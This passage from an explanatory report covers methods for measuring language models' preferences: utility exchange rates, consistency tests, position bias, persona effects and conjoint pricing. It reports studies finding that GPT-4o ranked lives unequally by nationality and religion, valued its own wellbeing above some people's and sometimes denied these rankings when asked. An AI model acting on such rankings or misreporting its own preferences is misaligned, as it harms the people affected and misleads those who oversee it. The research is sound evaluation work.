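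$$U_X(N) = a_X\ln N + b_X$$

The logarithm means that each doubling of the quantity $N$ adds the same amount of utility. The slope $a_X$ measures how much numbers matter, and $b_X$ is the utility of a single unit. To find how many units of $Y$ are worth $N_X$ units of $X$, she sets the two utilities equal and solves:

$$N_Y = \exp\left(\frac{a_X\ln N_X + b_X - b_Y}{a_Y}\right)$$

In an example with two imaginary countries, J and K, the utilities of $N$ lives are $U_J = 0.5\ln N + 1.15$ and $U_K = 0.5\ln N$. One life from J has a utility of 1.15. About ten lives from K have the same utility, because $U_K = 1.15$ when $\ln N = 2.3$. The exchange rate is therefore about ten lives from K to one from J.

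Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and one atheist life about as much as ten Christian lives. It valued Chinese lives above American ones, and Pakistani lives above both. They also compared wellbeing in quality-adjusted life years, where one unit is a year in full health. GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some well-known people. They note that the model may deny such rankings when asked about them directly.

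The imaginary example shows how a fairly modest bias can produce an extreme-sounding exchange rate of ten to one. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 1.15 means the model saves one person from J over one person from K in 76% of trials. The exchange rate depends as much on the slope as on the gap. The table keeps the 76% fixed and changes only the slope, which is the same for both countries.

| Slope | How often two lives from J beat one from J | Lives from K equal to one from J |
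|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 54% | 99 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 10 |
| 1 | 67% | 3.2 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.8 |

A very large exchange rate can therefore come from strong favouritism or from weak sensitivity to numbers. A model in the top row barely distinguishes between saving one person and saving two. That would be a serious fault in a system that allocates medical care, but it is different from contempt for people from K. Anyone reporting an exchange rate should report the slopes with it.

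The calculation also assumes that the logarithmic curve fits. The team considers the fit very close in most cases and drops any good whose curve has a mean squared error above 0.05. The calculation further assumes that one rate applies at every quantity, which is true only if the slopes are equal. If K's slope were 0.6 instead of 0.5, one life from J would be worth 6.8 lives from K, but 100 lives from J would be worth only about 315, or 3.2 each.

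Before publishing the rate, the researcher can check it by asking the model to choose between ten lives from K and one from J, in both orders. If the model values them equally, it should pick each about half the time. This check requires neither the curve nor any assumption about noise.

### Retraining a model towards a simulated citizens' assembly

*Utility Engineering* also tries to change a model's utilities. The team had estimated utilities for 150 US policy proposals and found that most models clustered tightly together, which they consider consistent with earlier reports of a left-leaning bias. They proposed the preferences of a citizens' assembly as an alternative target. In a real assembly, a group of people chosen by lottery hears evidence and deliberates on a contested question.

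Their assembly had no people in it. For each question, Llama 3.3 70B played six American citizens. The team drew each citizen's age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, income, marital status and state from US census data, and assigned a party, Democrat or Republican, at random. Each citizen voted for one of two outcomes. If five of the six chose A, the target probability $p$ for A was 83%. The team then fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to minimise

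$$L = -p\ln P(A) - (1-p)\ln P(B)$$

This loss is lowest when the model answers A with probability $p$ and B with probability $1-p$. A second term penalised changes in the model's internal activity on ordinary text, so that the model would keep its general abilities.

Training on 10,196 questions raised the model's agreement with the simulated majority from 73.2% to 90.6% on 2,550 test questions. It also moved the model away from the cluster of other models on the political map. The test questions were mostly new pairings of familiar outcomes, because all the questions used the same 373 outcomes and the average outcome appeared in about 55 training questions. This made the test easier than Mazeika and colleagues suggest when they describe the result as generalising to new scenarios.

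The target has weaknesses too. The simulated citizens voted separately and never deliberated, although deliberation is the main reason for holding an assembly. Six votes is also a small sample. If 60% of such citizens favoured A, six of them would produce a majority for A only 54% of the time and a tie 28% of the time. A model would be unlikely to reach 90.6% accuracy if many votes were that close, so the simulated citizens probably agreed on most questions, though real Americans might not.

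The team reasonably calls the experiment a proof of concept. It is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can greatly change a model's pattern of choices. But the method would work equally well with any other target, such as the preferences of the bank that wants its savings assistant to push plan B. For social alignment, the hard part is obtaining a target that the affected people would accept.

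### Do these utilities amount to values?

One objection is that the prompt has no option for indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first, which looks like a preference for the letter. Mazeika and colleagues reply that the model expresses indifference in a forced choice by always answering "A". When they raised the money to $10,000, GPT-4o chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car. Averaging over the two orders counts "always A" as an even split, and this improved held-out accuracy for a wide range of models.

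This is a good answer to the claim that letter preferences make the data worthless, but it doesn't show that the model is indifferent. A fixed bonus for the letter A would produce the same pattern, because it would decide the choice only when the two options were close in value. A sharper test is to raise the value of one option slightly. If a model is exactly indifferent between a car and $3,000, it should prefer $3,100 to the car. The amounts at which GPT-4o is known to switch are $1,000 and $10,000, so there may be a wide range in which it has no settled ranking.

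Averaging over the two orders can also understate the utility gap between outcomes. Suppose the true gap is 1, but the model's bias towards the letter A adds 3 to the utility of whichever outcome comes first. The model then chooses the better outcome 98% of the time when it comes first and 12% when it comes second, for an average of 55%. The fitted gap is 0.2 instead of 1. The outcomes are still ranked correctly, but the error could change an exchange rate a great deal.

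Refusals cause a related problem. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* credits half a vote to each option whenever it can't read a reply as "A" or "B", so a model that refuses to rank lives by religion would look indifferent. If the model does give a letter, the forced choice has stopped it from following any rule against such rankings. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that moral rules like this are hard to express as utilities, because an absolute prohibition would need an infinite value. So when GPT-4o denies favouring one nationality and then picks it in forced choices, we can't be sure that the choices are more honest than the denial.

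Another objection is that language models will never face these outcomes. No chatbot will own a kayak, and its answers in the exchange-rate experiment don't affect whether anyone lives or dies. As a partial reply, the team asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is evidence that the utilities aren't a by-product of the A/B format, but the choice of painting is still hypothetical. Stronger tests attach consequences to the choice, as *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* does by using outcomes with high utilities as incentives.

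The prompt's wording is also a problem because it asks which of two observations implies a better world. News that 100 people in country K survived a flood is also news that K had a flood. A model could prefer the same news about country J because it would rather K had no flood, without valuing people in K less. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by stating what happens to both groups under each option. If the exchange rate then moves towards one to one, the original wording accounted for part of the gap.

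Models may also hold different beliefs about the world, which makes their utilities harder to compare. In an example from Mazeika and colleagues, a model that believes someone has already cured cancer would place little value on hearing the news, though they report little distortion from this in practice. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, avoid some of the difficulty by measuring beliefs and choices together. They ask a model for its probabilities as well as its decision in a task, then estimate how much weight the model gives each kind of error, based on what best explains its decisions. For example, a model that recommends a biopsy might consider cancer likely, or it might treat a missed cancer as extremely serious. Its stated probability helps distinguish these explanations. The example is also realistic, because a doctor might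 ask a model about such a decision.

Other critics accept that the choices are coherent but don't find this remarkable. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that models behave as utility theory describes because developers train them on the assumptions of rational choice theory. This argument has some merit, since in reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula itself to fit the model that predicts raters' judgements. But it only concerns where the coherence came from, and a preference that came from training is still a stable disposition to choose. The argument is a better objection to the stronger claim in *Utility Engineering* that the utilities go beyond the biases in the training data. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which builds on the method, accepts that claim. The evidence for it doesn't seem strong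 enough, because a model that had only learned a common human ranking of outcomes would also make coherent choices.

A newer experiment suggests that models have learned much of such a ranking. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model could do this just by knowing which life most people prefer. If 70% of people prefer one life, two people drawn at random agree 58% of the time, while a model that always picks the more popular life agrees with a random person 70% of the time. The result is useful for predicting people's choices, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 would act on the same ranking.

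Finally, researchers disagree about how much the utilities depend on the setting. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the option labels, reworded the question and placed it after long records of software work. The utilities from GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, remained highly correlated throughout. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that the context in which a model is deployed shifts its ranking of countries. To examine how context affects utilities, the paper has models choose between every pair of 50 outcomes from six domains and fits separate utilities for each context. It fixes the outcome "no change" at zero so that all the contexts share a reference point.

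These findings are compatible, because a high correlation across hundreds of outcomes comes mainly from large differences, such as the one between an asteroid strike and a kayak. An exchange rate depends on small differences between similar outcomes, and the exponential in its formula magnifies any change in them. In the ten-to-one example, lowering J's utility by 0.3 would cut the rate from 10 to 5.5 and barely affect the overall correlation. A hospital that wants to know how an assistant ranks patients would need to estimate the utilities in its own setting, with the instructions the assistant will have.

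## Checking that the choices are consistent

Utilities describe a model's choices only if those choices are consistent. An assistant that manages a client's savings might prefer fund Y to fund X, Z to Y, and X to Z, and pay a £5 fee for each switch. If the client starts with X, after three switches they own X again and have £15 less, and whoever collects the fees can start again. Economists call this a money pump, and Buchanan and Foster warn that a counterparty could use one to drain wealth from anyone who delegates decisions to such a model.

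A more ordinary problem is that choices can depend on how the options are presented. If the assistant tends to choose whichever fund is listed first, a seller can win its business just by getting to the top of the list. A researcher who offers it X and then Y will also record a preference for X that she could have reversed by swapping the order.

### What consistency requires

Language models answer with some randomness, so researchers judge consistency by how often a model chooses each option. Monotonicity means that the model usually chooses a better option over a worse one, such as a fund with a higher return and lower risk over a fund that is worse on both counts. Transitivity means that if the model usually chooses X over Y and Y over Z, it also usually chooses X over Z.

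Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that adding an option doesn't change the odds between the existing ones. If fund X is chosen twice as often as fund Y when they are the only options, and a new fund Z takes 10% of the choices, X should get 60% and Y 30%. This requirement is unreasonable if Z is nearly a copy of X, because Z will then take choices mainly from X. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding a Z that is clearly worse than both X and Y.

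A model can meet these conditions and still have bad preferences. An assistant that always picks the fund that earns its bank the highest fee has transitive preferences. For the same reason, the finding in *Utility Engineering* that more capable models have more coherent preferences is not reassuring by itself.

### Looking for contradictions in how a model spends a budget

Economists can also test consistency by giving a chooser a budget, changing the prices and recording what it buys. Suppose one good costs 1 and another costs 2, and the chooser buys two units of the first and four of the second, written (2, 4), for a total of 10. It could have bought (4, 2) for 8, so it apparently prefers (2, 4). When the prices are swapped, it buys (4, 2) for 10, although (2, 4) would have cost 8, so it now apparently prefers (4, 2). No utility function that rises with the quantity of both goods can explain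 both purchases.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends this reasoning to any number of purchases. Let $x_t$ be the bundle that the chooser buys at prices $p_t$, and let $p_t\cdot x_s$ be the cost of another bundle $x_s$ at those prices. Buying $x_t$ reveals a preference for it over $x_s$ if $x_s$ would have cost no more than $x_t$, that is, if $p_t\cdot x_s \le p_t\cdot x_t$. GARP requires that if purchases reveal a preference for $x_t$ over $x_s$, directly or through a chain of such preferences, the chooser never buys $x_s$ when $x_t$ would have cost less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some continuous, concave and increasing utility function can explain them.

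Afriat's efficiency index measures how far a set of purchases falls short. It shrinks every budget by a factor $e$ and counts a preference as revealed only if

$$p_t\cdot x_s \le e\,(p_t\cdot x_t)$$

The index is the largest $e$, up to 1, at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, each rejected bundle costs 8 out of a budget of 10. If $e$ is 0.9, the reduced budget is 9, so both bundles still cost less than the budget and the contradiction remains. If $e$ is 0.8, the reduced budget is exactly 8, so neither bundle costs less and the contradiction disappears. The index is therefore 0.8, which economists interpret as the chooser wasting up to a fifth of its money.

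*Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that the index can equal 1 even when the choices violate GARP, if a comparison involves two bundles of exactly equal cost. Suppose the chooser's second purchase had been (4, 3) instead of (4, 2). At prices (1, 2), that bundle costs 10, the same as (2, 4). At prices (2, 1), it costs 11, while (2, 4) costs 8. The purchases still contradict each other, but the slightest cut in the budgets removes the tie, so the index is 1.

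A model can also get a perfect score by following a fixed rule that ignores what the goods are. If it always spends half its budget on each good, it behaves like someone maximising the product of the two quantities. If it spends everything on whichever good is listed first, it looks like someone who cares only about that good, so a model with total position bias would appear perfectly rational. Researchers can detect this bias by swapping the order of the goods.

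### From GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-V3

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave this test to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In each of 25 rounds, the model divided 100 points between two goods at random prices. Depending on the version, the goods were two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for itself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. Across 100 runs of each version, GPT-3.5's choices were more consistent than those of 347 Americans in a parallel experiment. Changing the temperature, or telling the model to act as someone of a particular age or gender, made little difference.

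GPT-3.5's choices became significantly less consistent when it saw the same prices as points per unit instead of units per point. Consistency also fell when the model had to pick from 11 ready-made bundles. The new price format did not change any of the budgets, so GPT-3.5 either reacted to the wording or handled the arithmetic less well.

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), co-written by two of the same researchers, repeated the risk and sharing tasks on newer models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had average consistency scores of at least 0.994 on both tasks. Two much smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, averaged between 0.953 and 0.994, while averages for people in comparable experiments range from 0.860 to 0.980. Random allocations scored significantly lower than all four models, so the tasks could detect inconsistency. The small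 models became less consistent when the team put all 25 decisions in one prompt or replaced free allocation with a choice of 21 options.

These scores are so close to 1 that the test can hardly distinguish between large models any more. It may still be useful in training. *Revealed Rationality* suggests varying prices and incomes, computing the index and penalising the model for any shortfall from 1. A developer who tried this would have to make sure that the model hadn't just learned to split every budget evenly.

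### Separating preference from position

For choices between two options, the researcher can measure position bias by asking every question in both orders. Suppose option A wins 95% of trials when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. The log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, are 2.94 and 0.41. Let $v$ be the model's preference for A and $b$ the bonus it gives to whichever option comes first. Then $v+b=2.94$ and $v-b=0.41$, so

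$$v = \tfrac12(2.94+0.41) \approx 1.67, \qquad b = \tfrac12(2.94-0.41) \approx 1.27$$

Without the position effect, A would win about 84% of trials. Averaging the percentages from the two orders would shrink the estimated preference to 1.24 in log-odds. Averaging the log-odds avoids this if the position effect is the same size in both orders.

The log-odds are infinite if A wins every trial in one order. A common remedy is to add half a win to each option's count, which turns 20 wins out of 20 into log-odds of 3.71. With three options, the researcher needs to test all six orders.

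Correcting each pair using its own reversed version is safer than subtracting one average bonus from all pairs, because the bonus can vary with the options. Buchanan and Foster estimated that Qwen 3 8B favoured the first option by 0.30 on one set of portfolio pairs and the second option by 0.97 on another. The researcher should report $b$ alongside $v$, because a customer's assistant will see the options in only one order, so the position effect will be part of its behaviour.

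### Twelve models choosing portfolios

Buchanan and Foster used this correction to test seven open-weight and five proprietary models in June 2026. They built menus from 170 portfolios with expected returns of 2% to 18% and standard deviations of 10% to 55%. They read the open-weight models' utilities directly from the logits. For most tests of the proprietary models, they sampled each menu 20 to 50 times. In the main experiment, none of the models reasoned before answering.

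The researchers ran six diagnostics. They tested completeness by measuring how often a model replied with one of the letters on offer, and reflexivity by offering the same portfolio as both A and B, which should produce an even split. They tested monotonicity with portfolios that were better on both return and risk, and transitivity with sets of three portfolios. To test continuity, they gradually moved one portfolio from worse to better than a fixed alternative and checked whether the model's preference switched along the way. To test independence of irrelevant alternatives, they added a third portfolio that was worse than both others.

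They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices between portfolios with expected return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, both in per cent:

$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2+\mu^2)$$

A positive $\beta$ means that the model is risk averse. A second parameter, the scale $\kappa$, is the change in log-odds when the gap in $V$ grows by 1, so it measures how decisively the model chooses. The table lists the models from most to least decisive.

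| Model | Scale κ | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Independence | Risk aversion β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.044 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 0.004 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.632 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.003 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.488 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.004 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.004 |
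| GPT-4o | 0.381 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.007 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.003 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.284 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.005 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.162 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.005 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.011 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.009 |

All twelve models scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity. Completeness was at least 0.90 except for Llama 3.1 70B, which gave about a quarter of its probability to replies that weren't on the menu. Transitivity was close to perfect in every model except Claude 4.5 Haiku, which scored 0.857. Buchanan and Foster overlook this score when they give 0.957 as the lowest. Haiku still ranked most sets of three consistently, and random choices would score 0.5.

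The reflexivity and independence scores are much worse, but they depend partly on how decisive a model is. Both use the formula $2/(1+e^{|d|})$, where $d$ is a difference in log-odds that should be zero. A model whose logits barely change in response to anything will have a small $d$ and a high score. Llama 3.1 8B has the highest scores on both diagnostics and the smallest scale. When Buchanan and Foster trained copies of this model to have the same risk attitude but scales of 1, 2 and 4, the independence score fell from 0.95 to 0.86 to 0.50.

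Expressing position bias in units of return makes the comparison fairer. On the pairs Buchanan and Foster used to estimate risk aversion, the average position effect was 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.57 for Gemma 4. Divided by each model's scale, a better position was equivalent to an extra 4.5 percentage points or so of expected return for Llama, but only about 0.4 points for Gemma.

The practical effect of position bias depends on how close the options are. Buchanan and Foster counted how often the open-weight models picked the same position in both orders, so that position alone decided the choice. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of pairs where one portfolio had a higher return but also a higher risk, and in 42% of pairs with roughly equal utility. In their main text, they say the bias is harmless because it appears only between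 identical portfolios, but the 14% figure contradicts this. Clients are also most likely to want advice on pairs with a real trade-off.

### How robust is the risk aversion?

The estimates of $\beta$ in the table imply that the models should choose different investments. Suppose portfolio A returns 5% with a standard deviation of 15%, and portfolio B returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. The two portfolios have equal utility when $\beta$ is about 0.0063. Based on these estimates, GPT-4o, Gemma 2, Ministral 3 and Llama 3.1 8B should choose A, and the other eight models should choose B.

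Buchanan and Foster also re-estimated $\beta$ for the open-weight models with two other prompts. Gemma 4 stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. But when the prompt presented the portfolios in a compact list, Ministral fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043, moving it from the most risk-averse of the seven to the middle of the group. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is almost risk neutral. No wording made any of the models risk-seeking, so the overall finding of risk aversion seems robust. The comparison between models is much less reliable, because rewording the question can change one model's estimate by more than the gap between two developers' models.

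When four of the smaller models explained their reasoning before choosing, position bias grew in all of them, even relative to their larger scales. In Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.17 to 2.63. This may not hold for much larger models with extensive training in reasoning.

Finally, Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen risk attitude $\beta^*$. For each pair of portfolios they calculated the log-odds that a chooser with this attitude would have, then adjusted the model to reduce the squared error

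$$\left[g - \kappa(\Delta\mu - \beta^*\Delta R)\right]^2$$

Here $g$ is the model's actual log-odds of choosing A, and $\Delta\mu$ and $\Delta R$ are the differences between A and B in $\mu$ and in $\sigma^2+\mu^2$. On new pairs, the model with a target of 0.0001 had an estimated $\beta$ of 0.000087, and the model with a target of 0.0045 had an estimate of 0.00456. Buchanan and Foster say both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals. By their own standard errors, both lie outside, but by too little to matter to an investor.

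Training a model towards a preference was not enough to make its choices consistent. An earlier version of the training, which mainly matched the target log-odds, gave independence scores of only 0.36 and 0.59. The final version also penalised position effects, cycles and changes in the odds when a worse option was added, which raised the scores to 0.95 and 0.80.

### Are the values artefacts of the format?

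In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that the answers researchers treat as a model's values largely reflect how the questions are asked. They put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reversing the answer scale, or asking the model to reply with an answer's text instead of its number, often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries' answers.

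They also had models compare cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The letters a model favoured depended on whether it had to give reasons first, and on whether it was told to act as a hiring manager, job applicant or career coach. Not all of this variation is an artefact, because an applicant and a manager could reasonably judge a letter differently, whereas the direction of an answer scale shouldn't affect anyone's opinion.

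They most directly challenge the finding that GPT-4o values people's lives differently depending on nationality. They had the model compare the lives of people from 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had reported. On a five-point scale, it answered "No preference" for every pair.

The result shows that we can't learn from a forced choice whether GPT-4o would discriminate when it is free not to. But the ranking may still mean something, because unequal values appeared on the four-point scale as well as in the original A/B choices, which would be surprising if they were only noise. GPT-4o could also be answering "No preference" to avoid comparing lives, rather than because it values them equally. To find out, a researcher could keep the neutral option and offer one life in one country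 against 100 in another. A model that values all lives equally should save the 100, while one that avoids the comparison will still answer "No preference".

The right test format depends on what the model will do. An assistant that decides which patient a doctor sees first may have no neutral option, so a forced choice resembles its task. A chatbot that answers questions about world affairs can decline to rank countries, so its test should include that option. Khan and colleagues accept that preferences may be stable in particular circumstances. Their evidence is a good reason to distrust a result from a single format, but not to stop measuring preferences.

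### One model with several sets of preferences

A model's choices depend on the character it is playing. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose which of two tasks to complete, with tasks ranging from maths problems to harmful requests. They used the method of *Utility Engineering* to fit utilities for the default assistant and for assigned personas. The utilities of an "evil" persona had a correlation of −0.146 with the default assistant's. This is closer to no relationship than to a reversal, so the assistant's preferences barely help predict the evil persona's choices. Smaller changes to the prompt, such as adding a sentence like "you adore cheese", also shifted choices about tasks that involved cheese.

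The personas still seem to share some internal workings. Gilg and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the default assistant's utilities from its internal activity. When applied to the evil persona's activity, the probe's predictions correlated with that persona's own utilities at +0.243. Across six personas, shifting Gemma's activity along the direction the probe had found, up for one task and down for the other, could also move the probability of choosing a task from about 5% to 95%. But a probe trained on Qwen's default assistant was useless for a version of Qwen that the team had fine-tuned to be sadistic.

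A model can choose consistently under every persona and still have different preferences under each. Wang and colleagues found that assigning models an occupation or other personal characteristics changed their preferences in economic games but had no significant effect on Afriat's index. Combining choices from different personas can create contradictions that don't appear within any one of them. In the earlier example, one persona might buy (2, 4) and another (4, 2). Each could have an index of 1, but their combined purchases would have an index of 0.8. *Revealed Rationality* therefore advises testing consistency within one persona at a time.

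Preferences that change with an assigned persona aren't necessarily a defect, since a firm may want its assistant to be cautious in one job and bold in another. But it is risky to assume that measurements of one persona apply to another. If a developer tests the default assistant and a firm deploys the model as an aggressive salesman, the test is poor evidence of how customers will fare.

### A checklist of perturbations

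Researchers can test stability by changing one feature of the question at a time and repeating the measurement. They should decide in advance which changes to make and what counts as a failure, and Khan and colleagues recommend registering such plans publicly. A useful threshold is the size of the difference the researcher wants to report. If one model is 20% more risk averse than another, but rewording the question changes either model's measured risk aversion by 50%, the comparison isn't reliable.

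| Change | What a stable preference should do |
|---|---|
| Reverse the options, or use every order if there are more than two | Favour the same option. Report the preference and the position effect separately |
| Replace A and B with other labels | Stay the same |
| Offer the same option twice | Split evenly |
| Paraphrase the question, or turn sentences into a table | Keep the same ranking and a similar strength |
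| Express the same amounts or prices in other units | Stay the same |
| Make one option slightly better | Choose that option at least as often |
| Test all three pairs among three options | Form no cycle, including in choices that the model must carry out |
| Add an option that is worse than all the others | Keep the same odds between the original options |
| Allow "no preference", then make the options very unequal | Use the neutral answer only when the options are close in value |
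| Raise the temperature | Become less decisive without changing the ranking |
| Ask for reasoning before the answer | Keep the same ranking. If it changes, report both results |
| Assign the persona and instructions the model will have in use | Remain consistent within that persona, even if the preferences differ from the default |
| Repeat the test on a new version of the model | Possibly change, so treat the earlier result as out of date until the test is complete |

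## Pricing trade-offs with conjoint analysis

A choice between two funds shows which one a model prefers, but not whether the return, the fee or the fund's place in the list made the difference. Market researchers have the same problem with products, and since the 1970s they have used conjoint analysis to deal with it. They describe each option as a set of features, vary several features at once, and infer the weight of each from people's choices. If price is one of the features, the weights also show how much the chooser would pay for each of the others.

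### Designing the choices

Researchers call a product's features its attributes, and the possible values of each attribute its levels. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had language models choose between hotel rooms with seven attributes taken from a 2015 study of a hotel in Hong Kong. These were the view, the floor, access to the hotel club, the contents of the free minibar, a guest smartphone, the right to cancel and the price, which ranged from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. With three floors, five prices and two levels for each of the other attributes, there are 480 possible rooms. Each prompt described two of them, told the model that the user relied on it to make all decisions, and asked it to choose A or B.

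The 480 rooms could form 114,960 pairs. The team drew 240 at random, using every room once. Random combinations keep the attributes roughly uncorrelated. If every room with a harbour view were also on the top floor, researchers couldn't tell whether the model wanted the view or the height. Researchers who can ask only a few questions often use a fractional factorial design, a subset of the combinations chosen to keep the attributes uncorrelated. An efficient design also uses the questions that should give the most precise estimates, for instance by leaving out pairs in which one room is both better and cheaper. This requires a guess about what the chooser values. A language model can answer thousands of questions cheaply, so random pairs are usually good enough. A few one-sided pairs are worth keeping to check that the model's choices are consistent.

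Best-worst scaling, which the market researcher Jordan Louviere devised in the late 1980s, gets more information from each question. The chooser sees a short list and picks the best and the worst item. If a model picks A as the best of four items and D as the worst, then B and C lie between them, so one question settles five of the six possible pairs. The simplest way to score an item is to subtract the number of times the model picks it as worst from the number of times it picks it as best, then divide by the number of times the item appears. The method suits lists without prices, such as ten principles an assistant might follow. Like utilities from paired comparisons, the scores are only relative.

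### From choices to prices

The usual analysis is the multinomial logit. It applies the softmax rule to options whose utility is a weighted sum of their attributes:

$$V_j = \sum_k \beta_k x_{jk}$$

Here $x_{jk}$ is the level of attribute $k$ in option $j$, and $\beta_k$ is the weight on that attribute. The researcher fits the weights the same way as Bradley-Terry utilities. If attribute $k$ of one option goes up by one unit, the log-odds of choosing that option over another change by $\beta_k$.

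A single weight is hard to interpret because it also depends on how decisive the model is. On a common scale, Reusens and colleagues estimated a price weight of −1.17 for Llama 3.3 70B and −13.25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini isn't eleven times as careful with money, though, because its weight on club access was also five times as large as Llama's. Dividing one weight by another cancels the difference in decisiveness. Dividing by the price weight gives the willingness to pay for an attribute:

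$$\text{WTP}_k = -\frac{\beta_k}{\beta_{\text{price}}}$$

Suppose an AI shopping agent is buying headphones. Each extra dollar lowers a product's utility by 0.04, and being first on the page raises it by 0.60. First position is therefore worth 0.60/0.04, or $15. If two identical pairs cost the same, the agent buys the first one 65% of the time. If the first one costs $15 more, the agent buys each half the time.

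If a certificate showing that the factory pays a living wage raises utility by 0.20, it is worth $5 to the agent, a third as much as first position. A seller who has to charge $8 more to pay those wages will lose sales, while one who charges $10 more to pay for first position will gain them. The dollar value is useful for social alignment because it puts an effect on outsiders, here factory workers, in the same units as the customer's savings. It doesn't show what the customer herself would pay for the certificate.

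### Three models choosing hotel rooms

Reusens and colleagues estimated these prices in Hong Kong dollars for models that had no information about the user. The last column comes from the 2015 study of people.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Each floor higher | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Access to the club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
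| Wine and beer in the minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

All three models paid less than people did for the view and several times as much as people did for a refundable booking. The human figures give a sense of scale but aren't correct answers, since a particular user might care a great deal about being able to cancel and not at all about the view.

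Some of these prices depend heavily on the prompt. Club access had the longest description, which mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When the team cut those details, Llama's price for it fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. This suggests that a hotel could sell more rooms to such an assistant by writing more about them, although the details describe real benefits, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. Information about the user had an even larger effect. After three examples in which the user had chosen the more expensive room, the price of club access rose by a factor of 6.4 for Llama, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 10 for Gemini.

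### When a price means nothing

Willingness to pay is calculated by dividing by the price weight, so it becomes unstable when that weight is close to zero. In the headphones example, a standard error of 0.01 on the price weight would give a plausible range of $10 to $29 for the value of first position. If the price weight were 0.001, first position would appear to be worth $600, although the agent would just be ignoring prices.

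Gemini did something similar when Reusens and colleagues told it that the user was on a business trip and the company was paying for everything. Its estimated willingness to pay for club access was HK$92,562, about 29 times the price of the most expensive room. Ignoring price was a reasonable response to that prompt, but the figure shows only that price barely affected the choice. When the team added examples in which the user had picked expensive rooms, Gemini's price weight became positive. Every willingness-to-pay estimate then turned negative, which taken literally means that the model would pay to avoid a harbour view.

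The calculation also fails if one attribute always decides. When the user was a student on a tight budget, Gemini took the cheaper room every time. The logit has no best estimate for such data because a larger price weight always fits better, and the choices don't show how much Gemini valued the view. If an agent always bought the certified headphones, the researcher could report only that the certificate was worth more than the largest price gap she had tested. The agent might be following a rule that can't be expressed as a price, such as never buying from certain factories.

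Even plausible price estimates can fall outside the range of the data. The largest price difference between two rooms was HK$1,600, so no pair could show Llama giving up HK$1,874 for club access, and that estimate relies on the formula. Before calculating any price, a researcher should check that the model usually takes the cheaper of two options that differ only in price. Reusens and colleagues left out four smaller models because they tended to choose the first option, appeared to prefer higher prices or made choices that the logit fitted poorly.

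### What shopping agents pay for

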